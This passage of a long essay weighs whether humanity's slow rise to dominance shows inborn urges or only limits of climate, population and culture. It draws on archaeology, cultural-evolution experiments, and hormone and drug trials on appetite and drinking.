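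A commenter on the essay explains the same excuses with one system. In his view, humans and other mammals plan by searching for thoughts that seem good and avoiding thoughts that seem bad. This generally works well, but it naturally leads them to deal with some unpleasant possibilities by not thinking about them. The late-night player then has a single planner with a predictable weakness. Another commenter asks about gamblers who believe that their next lottery ticket is a good bet. Unless the belief itself is pleasant, they seem to gain nothing from it in the short term, so it is unclear why a short-sighted system would produce it. These objections show that a late takeoff is compatible with both kinds of mind, but they do not refute the two-system account.

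*How minimal is our intelligence?* disputes the idea that intelligence determined when civilization began. It examines the writer Gwern's suggestion that, if civilization could have begun when people were less intelligent, we would now face the same problems with less intelligence to solve them. The essay finds no reason to think civilization would have come much sooner even if people 100,000 years ago had already had every gene variant that affects intelligence today. It attributes the delay mainly to climate, the available plants, and a genetic change in how the body makes a fatty acid, which allowed people to live away from lakes and rivers.

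The essay is more convincing as a list of alternative explanations than as a proof that minds stayed the same. It grants that 100,000 years is long enough for evolution to have changed people's attention spans, or their ability to live as specialists in a hierarchy, but says there is no evidence of such a change. Skulls and stone tools might not show that kind of change. The essay's disagreement with Bostrom does not help the takeover argument, though. Bostrom's explanation for the delay is that people were not clever enough, and the essay's is their surroundings. Urges could have added to the delay in either case, but neither explanation depends on them.

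### How much the delay counts as evidence

Even weak arguments can shift the odds, and probability theory gives a way to say by how much. To compare the mixture view with the view that people are fully strategic, take the odds that seemed right beforehand and multiply them by

P(delay if the mixture view is true) / P(delay if people are fully strategic).

The strength of this argument depends mostly on how likely fully strategic people were to be late in taking over the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay had a probability of 0.9 if the mixture view is true and only 0.05 if people are fully strategic. The delay then favours the mixture view by 18 to 1, and someone who began undecided should end up about 95 per cent confident in it. If strategic people would probably have been late too, with a probability of 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, and the same person should end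 up only 60 per cent confident.

It takes surprisingly little doubt to weaken the argument. Let b be the probability that conditions made an early takeover impossible for anyone, however good at planning. If conditions did allow one, keep the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. The ratio is then

(b + 0.9(1 − b)) / (b + 0.05(1 − b)).

| Chance that nobody could have taken over early (b) | Ratio in favour of the mixture view | Confidence of someone who began undecided |
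|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

A one in ten chance that nobody could have taken over the world reduces the original ratio by about two thirds. A ratio close to 18 to 1 requires near certainty that foragers who planned well enough could have conquered the world. Given the problems with food, knowledge and cooperation, that certainty seems hard to justify, and a b of at least a half seems more reasonable.

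We cannot tell whether a fully strategic species would typically need 5,000 years or 500,000 to take over a planet, because humans are the only technological species we know of. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* cites the absence of ruined elephant cities or traces of a lost whale civilization as evidence that intelligence has not tended to destroy the species that have it, but the same absence leaves us with no second case to compare with ours.

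The calculation also makes the mixture view look better supported than it is, because it compares that view with only one alternative. A species that planned poorly but lacked strong urges would also have taken over the world late, as would one that lived by habit or mostly copied its elders. If each of these views also gives the delay a probability of 0.9, the ratio between any of them and the mixture view is 1, so the delay doesn't favor any of them over the others. The delay is also little evidence against Stigler and Becker's claim that people have stable tastes and take account of what they must give up. Such people could reasonably have spent 300,000 years hunting and gathering if they didn't know of the alternatives or if the alternatives required giving up too much.

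The argument is therefore good evidence against the view, which few people hold, that humans have always been tireless, far-sighted and united in seeking power. It would be stronger evidence for urges if there were cases in which people knew of a better technique, had the land and climate to use it, stood to gain from it personally within their lifetimes, and still did not use it.

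## What archaeology and studies of culture say about the delay

Nearly all of the wait for human dominance came before anyone farmed. *Homo sapiens* lived in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026). *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* dates the first fossils that arguably look much like us, from sites in Morocco, Ethiopia and South Africa, to between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago.

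People then left Africa several times. *Early presence of Homo sapiens in Southeast Asia by 86–68 kyr* dates a skull bone from a cave in Laos to about 70,000 years ago. But Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* that the early migrants left no detectable ancestry in anyone outside Africa today. They trace most of the ancestry of people outside Africa to a small population that left about 50,000 years ago. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* puts that departure at about 60,000 years ago, and *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* puts it within the last 75,000 years.

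| Event | Years ago (rough) | Share of 300,000 years already gone |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0% |
| Lasting expansion out of Africa | 50,000 | 83% |
| First farming villages in the Near East | 11,000–9,000 | 96–97% |
| First states, in Mesopotamia | 5,500–5,000 | 98% |
| Industry, in Britain | 250 | 99.9% |

The delay consists of three gaps: about 250,000 years before the lasting expansion, about 40,000 between that expansion and farming, and about 10,000 between farming and industry. An explanation can work well for one gap and badly for another.

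### Climate

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that nobody could have developed farming during the last ice age. The Holocene, the warm period we live in, began 11,600 years ago. Before that, large areas were very dry, and plants grew less well because the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. The climate was also unstable. Off the coast of California, water temperatures rose and fell by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, but by only about 2°C in the Holocene. Greenland ice contains signs of abrupt warm and cold spells that lasted only a decade or two.

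Even today, bad weather destroys roughly 10 per cent of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues think that floods and droughts that now come once a century may have come once a decade during the ice age. If the climate near the equator was more variable than today's by as much as Greenland's was, an ice-age farmer would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Stored grain gets people through a winter, but it is little help against several bad years in a row. It made more sense to eat whatever had grown well that year, as the acorn gatherers of California did when they switched between kinds of oak. Even a very good planner in the ice age might therefore have considered growing wild wheat and decided to keep foraging.

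A plant-based diet also takes a long time to work out. Plants tend to be low in protein and are often toxic, and people who depend on them have to reorganise their whole year. Richerson and colleagues' argument therefore requires customs to change too slowly for people to develop farming between one climate swing and the next, but fast enough for them to do so within a few thousand years once the climate settled.

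The Natufians of the Near East fit well with the idea that an unstable climate delayed farming. From about 14,500 years ago, during a mild spell, they lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When a cold and unstable climate returned for about a thousand years, they went back to moving around. Carbon dioxide kept rising during the cold spell, so a shortage of it cannot explain why they gave up village life. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants once the climate was stable again.

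Some archaeologists think instead that hardship during the cold spell drove the Natufians to plant their first crops. Richerson and colleagues reply that the last ice age had about 15 similar swings, none of which led to farming. This reply is reasonable for the later swings, since people had the basic tools for processing plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, but weaker for the earlier ones, when people may not have had those tools. The best evidence for the climate explanation is that people in several unconnected parts of the world began to rely more heavily on plants after the ice age, and nobody is known to have done so before its final few thousand years. It would be an odd coincidence if they had all become better planners, or less impulsive, at about the same time.

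The explanation fits less well with the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide was higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years. Some records suggest that the climate was stable from 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, though others suggest that it varied a lot. Richerson and colleagues add that people at the time were probably not mentally or culturally capable of farming. Newer finds make the claim about mental ability harder to defend. Hallett and colleagues point to repeated signs of symbolic behaviour in Africa and southwest Asia between 130,000 and 71,000 years ago, and doubt that a sudden improvement in people's minds explains their later success outside Africa.

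But farming seems to need much else besides a stable climate. People in Australia and most of western North America were still foraging when Europeans arrived, after more than 11,000 years of stable Holocene climate.

### How many people there were to have ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that others can use the result. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast. If better technology means more food, and more food means more people, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. The number of people added each year is then

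c × p²,

where p is the population and c is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 100,000 years, the first ten would take just under 200,000, and the last five of those would take only about 6,000. Almost nothing would happen for most of that time, and then everything would happen at once, even if people's minds and motives never changed.

Kremer found that world population grew roughly in this way for most of history, although the figures for ancient times are little better than guesses. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other when the ice melted. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The theory predicts this ranking because it matches the regions' order by size, but four regions is a very small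 sample, and the people in them also had different plants and animals to work with.

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) applied a related idea to the period before farming. In their simulations, people copy a skilled person, and most copies are slightly worse than the original. In a large or well-connected population, someone occasionally does better than the person they copied, and the skill improves, but in a small and isolated population the skill can disappear. Powell and his colleagues used genetic data to estimate that Europe about 45,000 years ago was roughly as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been about 100,000 years ago. Ornaments and more complex tools became common in each place around those times.

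Krist Vaesen and others (2016) replied that the simulations' assumptions about copying do not fit many real foragers, and that studies of recent foragers often find no link between group size and the complexity of tools. Experiments give some support to the idea that group size matters. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, reports that improvements build up more readily in groups that are larger or only partly connected.

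Hallett and colleagues provide evidence about the long first gap. They collected 479 dated layers, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, from archaeological sites across Africa and compared each with the climate and vegetation of its time. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used forests and deserts that they had rarely lived in before. In 91 of 100 runs of the analysis, a model in which people's use of habitats changed over time did better than one in which people only followed the climate. This wider use of habitats may explain why the migrants of 50,000 years ago succeeded where earlier ones had failed. By then, people in parts of Africa had begun to burn vegetation, store water and eat a wider range of foods.

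This does not show that the population had grown, and Hallett and colleagues warn against assuming it had, because deserts could not have fed many people. They think people moved between habitats more and so met other groups more often. More contact would still help ideas spread, and in Powell's simulations that matters as much as the number of people.

Kremer's theory differs from the claim that farming began because the world had filled up. Richerson and colleagues reject that claim because populations grow so fast that foragers would have filled their land long before farming began.

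### Techniques that nobody understands

Population matters to inventions only if people can pass them on. Esther Herrmann and others (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts is larger or using a stick to reach something. The children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of these right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. Other tests were about dealing with people, such as following a pointing hand or copying the solution to a puzzle. The children got about 74 per cent of these right and the apes about half as many.

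The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experimenters belonged to the children's species but not the apes'. It also does not show that adults are no better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, since toddlers are still developing. But if children are this good at learning from other people before they are any better than chimpanzees at handling objects, a lot of human success may depend on copying. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes the "ratchet effect", in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own. Many researchers think this is one of the main differences between human culture and that of other apes. The result is cumulative culture, which means knowledge and techniques beyond what one person could invent.

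In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid before anyone drinks it, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but someone who only boiled the root could slowly poison her family over many years and would have little chance of working out why. A cook who used her own judgement might well drop the extra days of work, and she would see no sign that she was wrong. The Portuguese brought manioc to Africa without the whole method, and Henrich notes that cyanide poisoning is still a problem there.

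Bows are a less extreme case. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, depend on them for hunting. Researchers asked skilled Hadza bow-makers how changes to a bow would affect it, and compared their answers with engineering research. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and the researchers found no statistical evidence that older men understood more. *Cultural evolution* (2021) concludes that people can develop sophisticated technology without fully understanding how it works.

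Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tried to observe this in a laboratory in France. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes the task, in which players slid a weight along each of a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. There were 14 chains of five players. Each player had five attempts, and the next player in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two attempts. The first players' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth players' averaged 145.7, close to the maximum possible speed of about 154. After playing, each person looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. Players' understanding did not improve along the chain, as the average score was 4.60 for the first players and 4.47 for the fifth.

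In another 14 chains, players also passed on a written theory. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass is when it starts. Of the 56 players who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Players who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying different kinds of wheel. Their wheels improved no faster than those of players without a theory.

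A team in Lyon noticed that the test let players answer "no difference" for each pair of wheels, although this was always wrong. Someone who expected the three answers to be equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points whatever they knew about wheels. The team built its own wheel, wrote tests without that option, and added people who had never seen the wheel in action. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

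In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg and scored each written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four players in a chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the pairs test were unrelated to theory scores or wheel speed. They argue that the players had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them, so the test did not measure much of what they had learned.

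This is a serious problem for the claim that understanding stood still. The students were not guessing blindly either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Morin points out that they avoided settings that made the wheel worse in every way. In reply to similar criticism, Derex and Boyd say they never claimed that reasoning plays no role. They add that their critics neglect how much time and energy people would need to learn such skills without help.

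In all three experiments, people who started from someone else's work ended up with faster wheels. But players could see how fast a wheel was as soon as it had rolled a metre. A new crop takes a season to grow, and badly prepared manioc takes years to cause harm. Real customs probably improve much more slowly than wheels, as the long delay would lead us to expect.

Copying of this kind does not fit neatly into either half of the mixture view. A woman who leaves manioc for two more days is not following an urge, since nobody is born wanting to do that and she would probably prefer to eat sooner. If she cannot say what the two days are for, she is not reasoning strategically either. She might have a strategic reason to trust her elders, as a patient does to trust a doctor, or she might be following an inborn tendency to copy. One test is whether she drops the step when someone she has good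 reason to trust tells her it does nothing. The manioc case still supports the rival view that much of what looks like foresight is socially learned routine, at least for techniques whose benefits are slow or hard to see.

### Farming that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the spread of farming as his historical example of a change that competition caused and almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so there were more of them, and they tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were, by Assadi's account, worse fed and more diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody was in a position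 to choose for humanity.

Richerson and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call a competitive ratchet, but they leave more room for choice. In their account, farmers might have bought a forager's land at a good price, or persuaded him that he could get richer by farming. Richerson and colleagues also consider it debatable whether farming always damaged health.

The evidence on health comes mostly from bones and teeth, which can be misleading. James Wood and others (1992) pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* that a disease marks a skeleton only if it lasts long enough. Marked bones may therefore belong to someone who was strong enough to live with an illness for years, while a person who died of it in a week may have left no sign of it. So a cemetery full of damaged skeletons does not prove that a village was sicker than the foragers before it.

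If early farmers really were less healthy than foragers, this helps explain why foragers did not hurry to take up farming. A person who was eating well from wild plants and game had little reason to start farming just because it would let the region support five times as many people. Foraging became dangerous only once the neighbours were farming and had become far more numerous. This explains the slow start of farming better than it explains the 250,000 years before the lasting expansion, when there were no farmers to compete with.

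The need for coordination may also help explain the gap between farming and industry. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd argue that humans became able to live in vast societies in two stages. In their account, the first took several hundred thousand years, during which people evolved the capacity for cumulative culture and came to live in larger, more cooperative groups. Even then, large groups of strangers needed rules that most of them accepted, and these rules may have developed slowly.

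### Ignorance or urges

Climate probably accounts for most of the 40,000 years between the lasting expansion and farming, since people in many places began to rely on plants soon after the climate improved. It accounts for less of the 250,000 years before that, which included at least one warm period. The best available explanation for that earlier gap is that know-how accumulated slowly and populations were small and scattered, but the evidence is thin. Growing populations and the slow development of institutions could explain the 10,000 years or so since farming began, without any change in how people think. It therefore seems very unlikely that even perfect planners could have taken over the world during most of the last ice age, which weakens the takeover argument.

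None of this rules out a role for urges. Suppose two bands of foragers never take up farming, one because nobody has noticed that seeds can be sown, and the other because when someone saves a basket of seed for spring, her companions eat it in February, knowing they will regret it. An archaeologist would find the same hearths, bones and stone tools at both camps. Hallett's 479 layers average about one per 220 years for the whole of Africa, so a few failed attempts at planting would almost certainly leave no trace.

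The most promising cases for showing that an urge delayed farming are places where people had the right climate and could have learned to farm from others, but did not. Parts of western North America may be examples, since the foragers there had farmers to their southeast. But Californians knew how to gather and prepare acorns and could live well on them, and they may have judged correctly that farming would mean more work for worse food. To conclude that an urge stopped them, we would need to know that they wanted to farm and thought they should. Researchers could ask Hadza bow-makers what they understood about their bows, but they can't ask foragers who died 10,000 years ago why they didn't farm.

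## Evidence for built-in drives from genes, hormones and conditioned responses

Researchers can look for inborn drives directly by running experiments with living people. They first have to know what would count as inborn, which biologists argued about for much of the twentieth century.

### What "innate" can mean

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that animals inherit certain movements just as they inherit bones. In 1938 he and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose uses the underside of its bill to roll a stray egg back to the nest. If they took the egg away partway through, the goose often finished the movement anyway. Lorenz also kept a starling that went through the motions of catching and swallowing flies in a room that had none. He concluded that energy for each instinctive act builds up inside an animal until something triggers the act, and that the energy can overflow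 if nothing does. He recommended testing whether an act was innate by raising an animal with no chance to learn it and seeing whether the animal still did it.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* (1953) that an animal raised alone can still learn from its food, its cage and its own body. He described an experiment by Bernard Riess, who raised rats on powdered food in cages with nothing they could pick up. When Riess later gave them paper strips, they scattered the strips and didn't build nests, although other rats build nests without being taught. They had apparently missed some ordinary experience of carrying things. Lehrman thought calling nest-building innate discouraged people from looking for such experiences.

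Later experiments supported both men to some extent. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who worked with Lorenz, noticed that Riess had tested his rats in an unfamiliar cage, where rats tend to explore before they do anything else. When he gave inexperienced rats paper in their home cages, many of them built nests. But Gilbert Gottlieb found a case that fitted Lehrman's argument well. Newly hatched mallards normally prefer a mallard mother's call to a chicken's. Gottlieb silenced some mallards before they hatched, so that they couldn't hear their own peeping, and they no longer reliably preferred the mallard. Mallards don't have to be taught the preference, but to develop it reliably they need to hear their own peeping, an experience few people would have thought to look for.

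In 1970 Lehrman pointed out that people use "innate" in two senses. They may mean that a difference between individuals comes from a difference in their genes, or that a trait develops in much the same way in a wide range of surroundings. Having two legs is innate in the second sense, but when people differ in how many legs they have, the cause is usually an accident, not a gene.

The mixture view requires only that humans have drives and reactions that develop reliably in most surroundings, which is much less than Lorenz claimed. It can be true even though human hunger has no fixed movement like the goose's and few biologists now believe in the stores of energy he proposed.

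### Newborn babies and taste

Testing newborn babies limits the effects of learning, because they have had little time to learn anything. In 1973 Jacob Steiner reported putting drops of flavoured liquid on the tongues of newborns, many of whom had not yet had their first feed. Sweet liquid made them relax their faces and suck, and some almost seemed to smile. Sour liquid made them purse their lips, and bitter liquid made them gape, turn down the corners of their mouths and try to get rid of it. Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster (1988) also found different expressions for different tastes in 12 babies about two hours old.

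Steiner also tested a few infants born without a forebrain, who rarely live for more than a few days. They made much the same faces. The reaction therefore doesn't depend on the cortex, the part of the brain that people need for deliberate reasoning, or on knowing that bitter plants are often poisonous.

Lehrman might have replied that even a newborn has had months to learn. Foetuses swallow the fluid around them, which takes on flavours from what the mother eats. Julie Mennella and others (2001) asked some pregnant women to drink carrot juice regularly, and their babies later showed fewer signs of dislike when eating carrot-flavoured cereal. So experience in the womb may contribute to a baby's liking for some flavours, but it is less likely to explain why babies gape at strongly bitter liquids, which they have probably never tasted.

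Facial reactions to tastes are better evidence of inborn likes and dislikes than of a drive to find food. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren (1978) cut the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem in rats. The rats still swallowed sugar water and rejected bitter quinine, but they did not eat on their own and had to be fed through a tube to survive. Inborn reactions can also lose their influence over what people do, as when someone learns to enjoy the bitterness of black coffee.

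### Children without leptin

The evidence for hunger as a drive is more direct. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and when the brain detects very little of it, it responds as if the body were starving. In 1997 a team in Cambridge described two severely obese cousins who were missing a single letter of DNA in their leptin genes and made almost none of the hormone. They were normal at birth, but they were constantly hungry, asked for food soon after meals and got very upset if they didn't get it.

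Sadaf Farooqi and others (1999) gave the older cousin, a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94 kilograms, daily injections of leptin. She lost about 16 kilograms in a year. In 2002 they reported on three children they had treated for up to four years. When offered as much food as they wanted, the children ate far less than before treatment, 84 per cent less in one case. One boy weighed 42 kilograms at three and 32 kilograms at seven, although he had grown taller.

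A change in the children's beliefs or plans does not easily explain this. A three-year-old does not plan to lose weight over four years, and a leptin injection contains no information about food. The children had not learned to overeat from their families either, since they stopped overeating when they got the hormone, while still living in the same homes.

Farooqi and others (2007) also scanned the brains of two young people with the same condition while they looked at pictures of food. Before treatment, pictures of food they liked made them want to eat even when they had just eaten. After a week of leptin, the pictures did this only when they had fasted. The hormone seems to have restored the normal effect of fullness in reducing the desire to eat.

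Leptin deficiency is extremely rare, and most people with obesity have plenty of leptin, so these children's cases don't explain why most people overeat. But they do let researchers identify a drive independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A test can detect the missing letter of DNA without any record of how much the children ate, so the old complaint that McDougall invented instincts to explain behaviour does not apply here.

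Another rare case suggests that people can crave something they need without knowing that they need it. Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter (1940) described a boy whose adrenal glands did not work properly, so his body kept losing salt. As a small child he licked the salt off crackers and then began to eat it by the spoonful, and "salt" was one of his first words. When he was three and a half, hospital staff who did not understand his illness put him on an ordinary diet without the extra salt, and he died within days. He may have learned that salt made him feel better, so we can't be sure that his craving was inborn. But he had kept himself alive for years without understanding his illness.

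### Semaglutide, food and alcohol

A drug that resembles a hormone can also change appetite in adults with ordinary genes. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which reduces appetite among other things, and the drug semaglutide imitates it. In the STEP 1 trial (Wilding and others, 2021), 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese received weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9 per cent of their weight on average, and the placebo group 2.4 per cent. In a smaller trial, people who had taken semaglutide for 20 weeks ate about 35 per cent less at a lunch where they could have as much as they liked, and they reported less hunger and fewer cravings.

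STEP 1 randomly assigned people to semaglutide or a placebo, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs and long-term goals at the start. Both groups then got the same advice, and neither knew who had the real drug. Taking semaglutide doesn't give people new knowledge about nutrition or a new reason to be thin. If people who take it want less food, then their desire for food can change without a change in their beliefs or long-term goals.

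The weight regain after the trial is consistent with this. A year after people stopped taking semaglutide, they had regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. They presumably still remembered what they knew about food and still cared about their health. But they had also stopped getting advice, which may explain some of the regain.

Semaglutide also seems to affect the desire for alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 people either low doses of the drug or a placebo over nine weeks. They excluded anyone who was trying to drink less, so the drug could not be helping participants achieve that goal. Before treatment and after eight weeks, the researchers offered each participant their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying the first sip for up to 50 minutes, and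 then drink as they liked for two hours.

People on semaglutide drank less in the second session, although only 25 people had complete results, partly because some chose not to drink. The drug had no clear effect on whether people drank or on how long they waited for the money. In daily life, people on semaglutide had weaker cravings and fewer drinks on days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. Perhaps they kept to their usual occasions for drinking but wanted less once they had started, though the trial was too small to tell.

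Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, tested a higher dose for 26 weeks on 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and did want help with their drinking. All of them had access to therapy. At the start they drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. That number fell by about 12 in the semaglutide group and about 8 in the placebo group. Craving also fell more with semaglutide.

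These figures come from what patients remembered drinking, but Klausen and colleagues also measured a substance in the blood that the body makes from alcohol. It fell in the semaglutide group, which makes it more likely that the effect was real. It did not change in the placebo group, so those patients may have exaggerated when they reported drinking much less than before.

Because other trials conflict, it is too early to conclude that such drugs reduce drinking by weakening people's automatic responses to cues. In a trial of semaglutide tablets, people had fewer days of heavy drinking and less craving in general, but the drug failed on the trial's main measure, which was how much craving people felt when researchers exposed them to a cue for alcohol (AJMC, 2026). Klausen and colleagues describe an earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, that had nearly the opposite result. Exenatide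 weakened the brain's response to alcohol cues but did not reduce heavy drinking overall, although it may have done so in people with obesity.

### Whether the drug only changes a payoff

Someone who believes in a single planner can accept all of these results. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of pleasure from a glass of wine, and the drawbacks, which are the money spent and the lost sleep, amount to 7. She drinks it. If semaglutide reduces the pleasure to 6, or adds 4 units of nausea, the drawbacks outweigh the pleasure and she leaves it. She has made the best choice both times, without any urge overruling her.

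Nausea could explain why people drink less on semaglutide. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, 57 per cent of patients on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7 per cent on placebo. Some patients may also have guessed from it which group they were in, even though they wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that they wouldn't notice a click from the semaglutide pen. But nausea probably explains little of the drug's effect on weight. Sean Wharton and others (2022) estimated that stomach and bowel problems accounted for less than one percentage point of the extra weight loss on semaglutide. There is no equally good estimate for the effect on drinking.

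Even when it causes no nausea, the drug may make food and drink less enjoyable, and a person planning what to consume would take this into account. The trials therefore can't show whether the drug weakens an urge that bypasses planning or reduces a pleasure that people consider when they plan.

Even if this reply is right, a hormone can set how much people want food or alcohol, whatever they think about its value. That refutes a version of the single-planner view in which people want things only because they judge them useful. The patients in Copenhagen had asked for help to drink less but were still drinking heavily on most days. They may have had one planning process with two conflicting goals, or a goal and an urge that got in its way.

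Better evidence that automatic responses can bypass planning would come from a case where the response stops someone from getting what they want. If a hungry animal loses food by running towards it, the animal is not giving up the food for something it likes more.

### Running away from food to get it

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Wayne Hershberger (1986) tested chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. If the cup started a metre away and the chick ran half a metre towards it, the cup retreated by a metre and ended up a metre and a half away. If the chick instead walked a metre in the other direction, the cup followed it for two metres and caught up. A chick therefore had to walk away from the food to eat, but the chicks kept chasing the cup and did not learn to walk away even after a lot of training.

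A chick wouldn't need to understand such a strange rule to learn it, because an animal that just repeated whatever had worked before would gradually start to walk away. Pavlovian approach seems to have stopped the chicks from learning this. The reaction did harm in Hershberger's experiment, but such situations are rare. It is normally very useful, and as Mugan and colleagues point out, an animal can use such reactions even in a situation that is completely new to it.

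David and Harriet Williams (1969) got a similar result with pigeons and a much simpler rule. A small disc lit up for a few seconds, and then food arrived unless the pigeon had pecked the disc. The pigeons would have done best by never pecking, but many kept pecking and lost a lot of food.

One objection is that the chicks had already eaten from the cup, so they had learned that approaching it led to food and may have been following a habit. Habit explains the results of a rat experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) much less well. Whenever a certain lever appeared, the researchers squirted an extremely salty solution into each rat's mouth. The rats hated it and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies act as if they were badly short of salt, which had never happened to them. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went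 straight to it and began to sniff and nibble it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state.

The rats had never received a reward for approaching the lever, so their approach was not a habit. It wasn't a fixed reflex either, because the same cue repelled them one day and attracted them soon after. The experiment also makes it more plausible that the boy who ate salt by the spoonful had an inborn appetite for it, since the rats wanted salt before they could have learned that it would help.

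### Holding still to win

Humans are much better than chicks at following strange rules, so researchers need a subtler test for them. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, had 47 adults play a game in which each round began with one of four abstract patterns. A circle then appeared on the left or right of the screen, and the player could either press the key for that side or do nothing. Two of the patterns meant that the player might win £1, and the other two meant that they might lose £1. Within each pair, pressing was the right choice for one pattern and doing nothing was right for the other. This created four conditions:

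- press to win
- press to avoid losing
- hold still to win
- hold still to avoid losing

The players had to work out for themselves which pattern was which, over 60 rounds with each. Luck made this harder, because the right choice brought the better result only 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong choice brought it 20 per cent of the time.

Players learned about equally well from wins and losses, but they were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding still to avoid a loss than at holding still to win. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* gives the success rates from a later experiment with the same design. These are for the players who took a placebo:

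| | Pressing was right | Holding still was right |
|---|---|---|
| Player could win money | 96% | 54% |
| Player could lose money | 78% | 86% |

People found it very hard to hold still when they expected a reward, and their success rate was close to chance. This can't be because holding still is difficult in itself, since the same players managed it 86 per cent of the time when they were trying not to lose. In the 2012 experiment, two players did well in the other three conditions but hardly ever held still to win.

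Guitart-Masip and colleagues explain this with a model in which each option has a weight, and the option with the greater weight is more likely to win. The weights are

weight of pressing = learned value of pressing + b + p × value of the cue,

weight of holding still = learned value of holding still.

The learned values track the results of each choice so far. The constant b is a general tendency to press, which players had from the start. The value of the cue tracks what has followed that pattern, whatever the player did, and p is how strongly this value affects pressing. A cue for reward therefore encourages pressing and a cue for loss discourages it, even if the player's own experience supports the opposite choice.

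Suppose that a player has learned that pressing is worth −0.2 and holding still is worth −0.5, because pressing prevents some of the losses. The cue itself has a value of −0.5, p is 0.8 and b is 0. The weight of pressing is then

−0.2 + 0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.6,

which is less than −0.5. The player is now more likely to freeze than to act, although acting pays better. The difference is small, so they would not freeze every time. If we leave out random slips, the model's probability of pressing is

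1 / (1 + e^(weight of holding still − weight of pressing)),

which is about 47 per cent here. Without the effect of the cue it would be about 57 per cent.

In this model, caring more about the money doesn't help people overcome the bias, because it increases the value of the cue along with everything else. If every value in the example were five times as large, a player without the bias would press 82 per cent of the time, but a player with it would press only 38 per cent of the time. The bias would do more harm than it did at the original values. The single-planner view predicts the opposite, since a planner should make fewer mistakes when they want the prize more. An experiment that varied the stakes could help decide between the two views.

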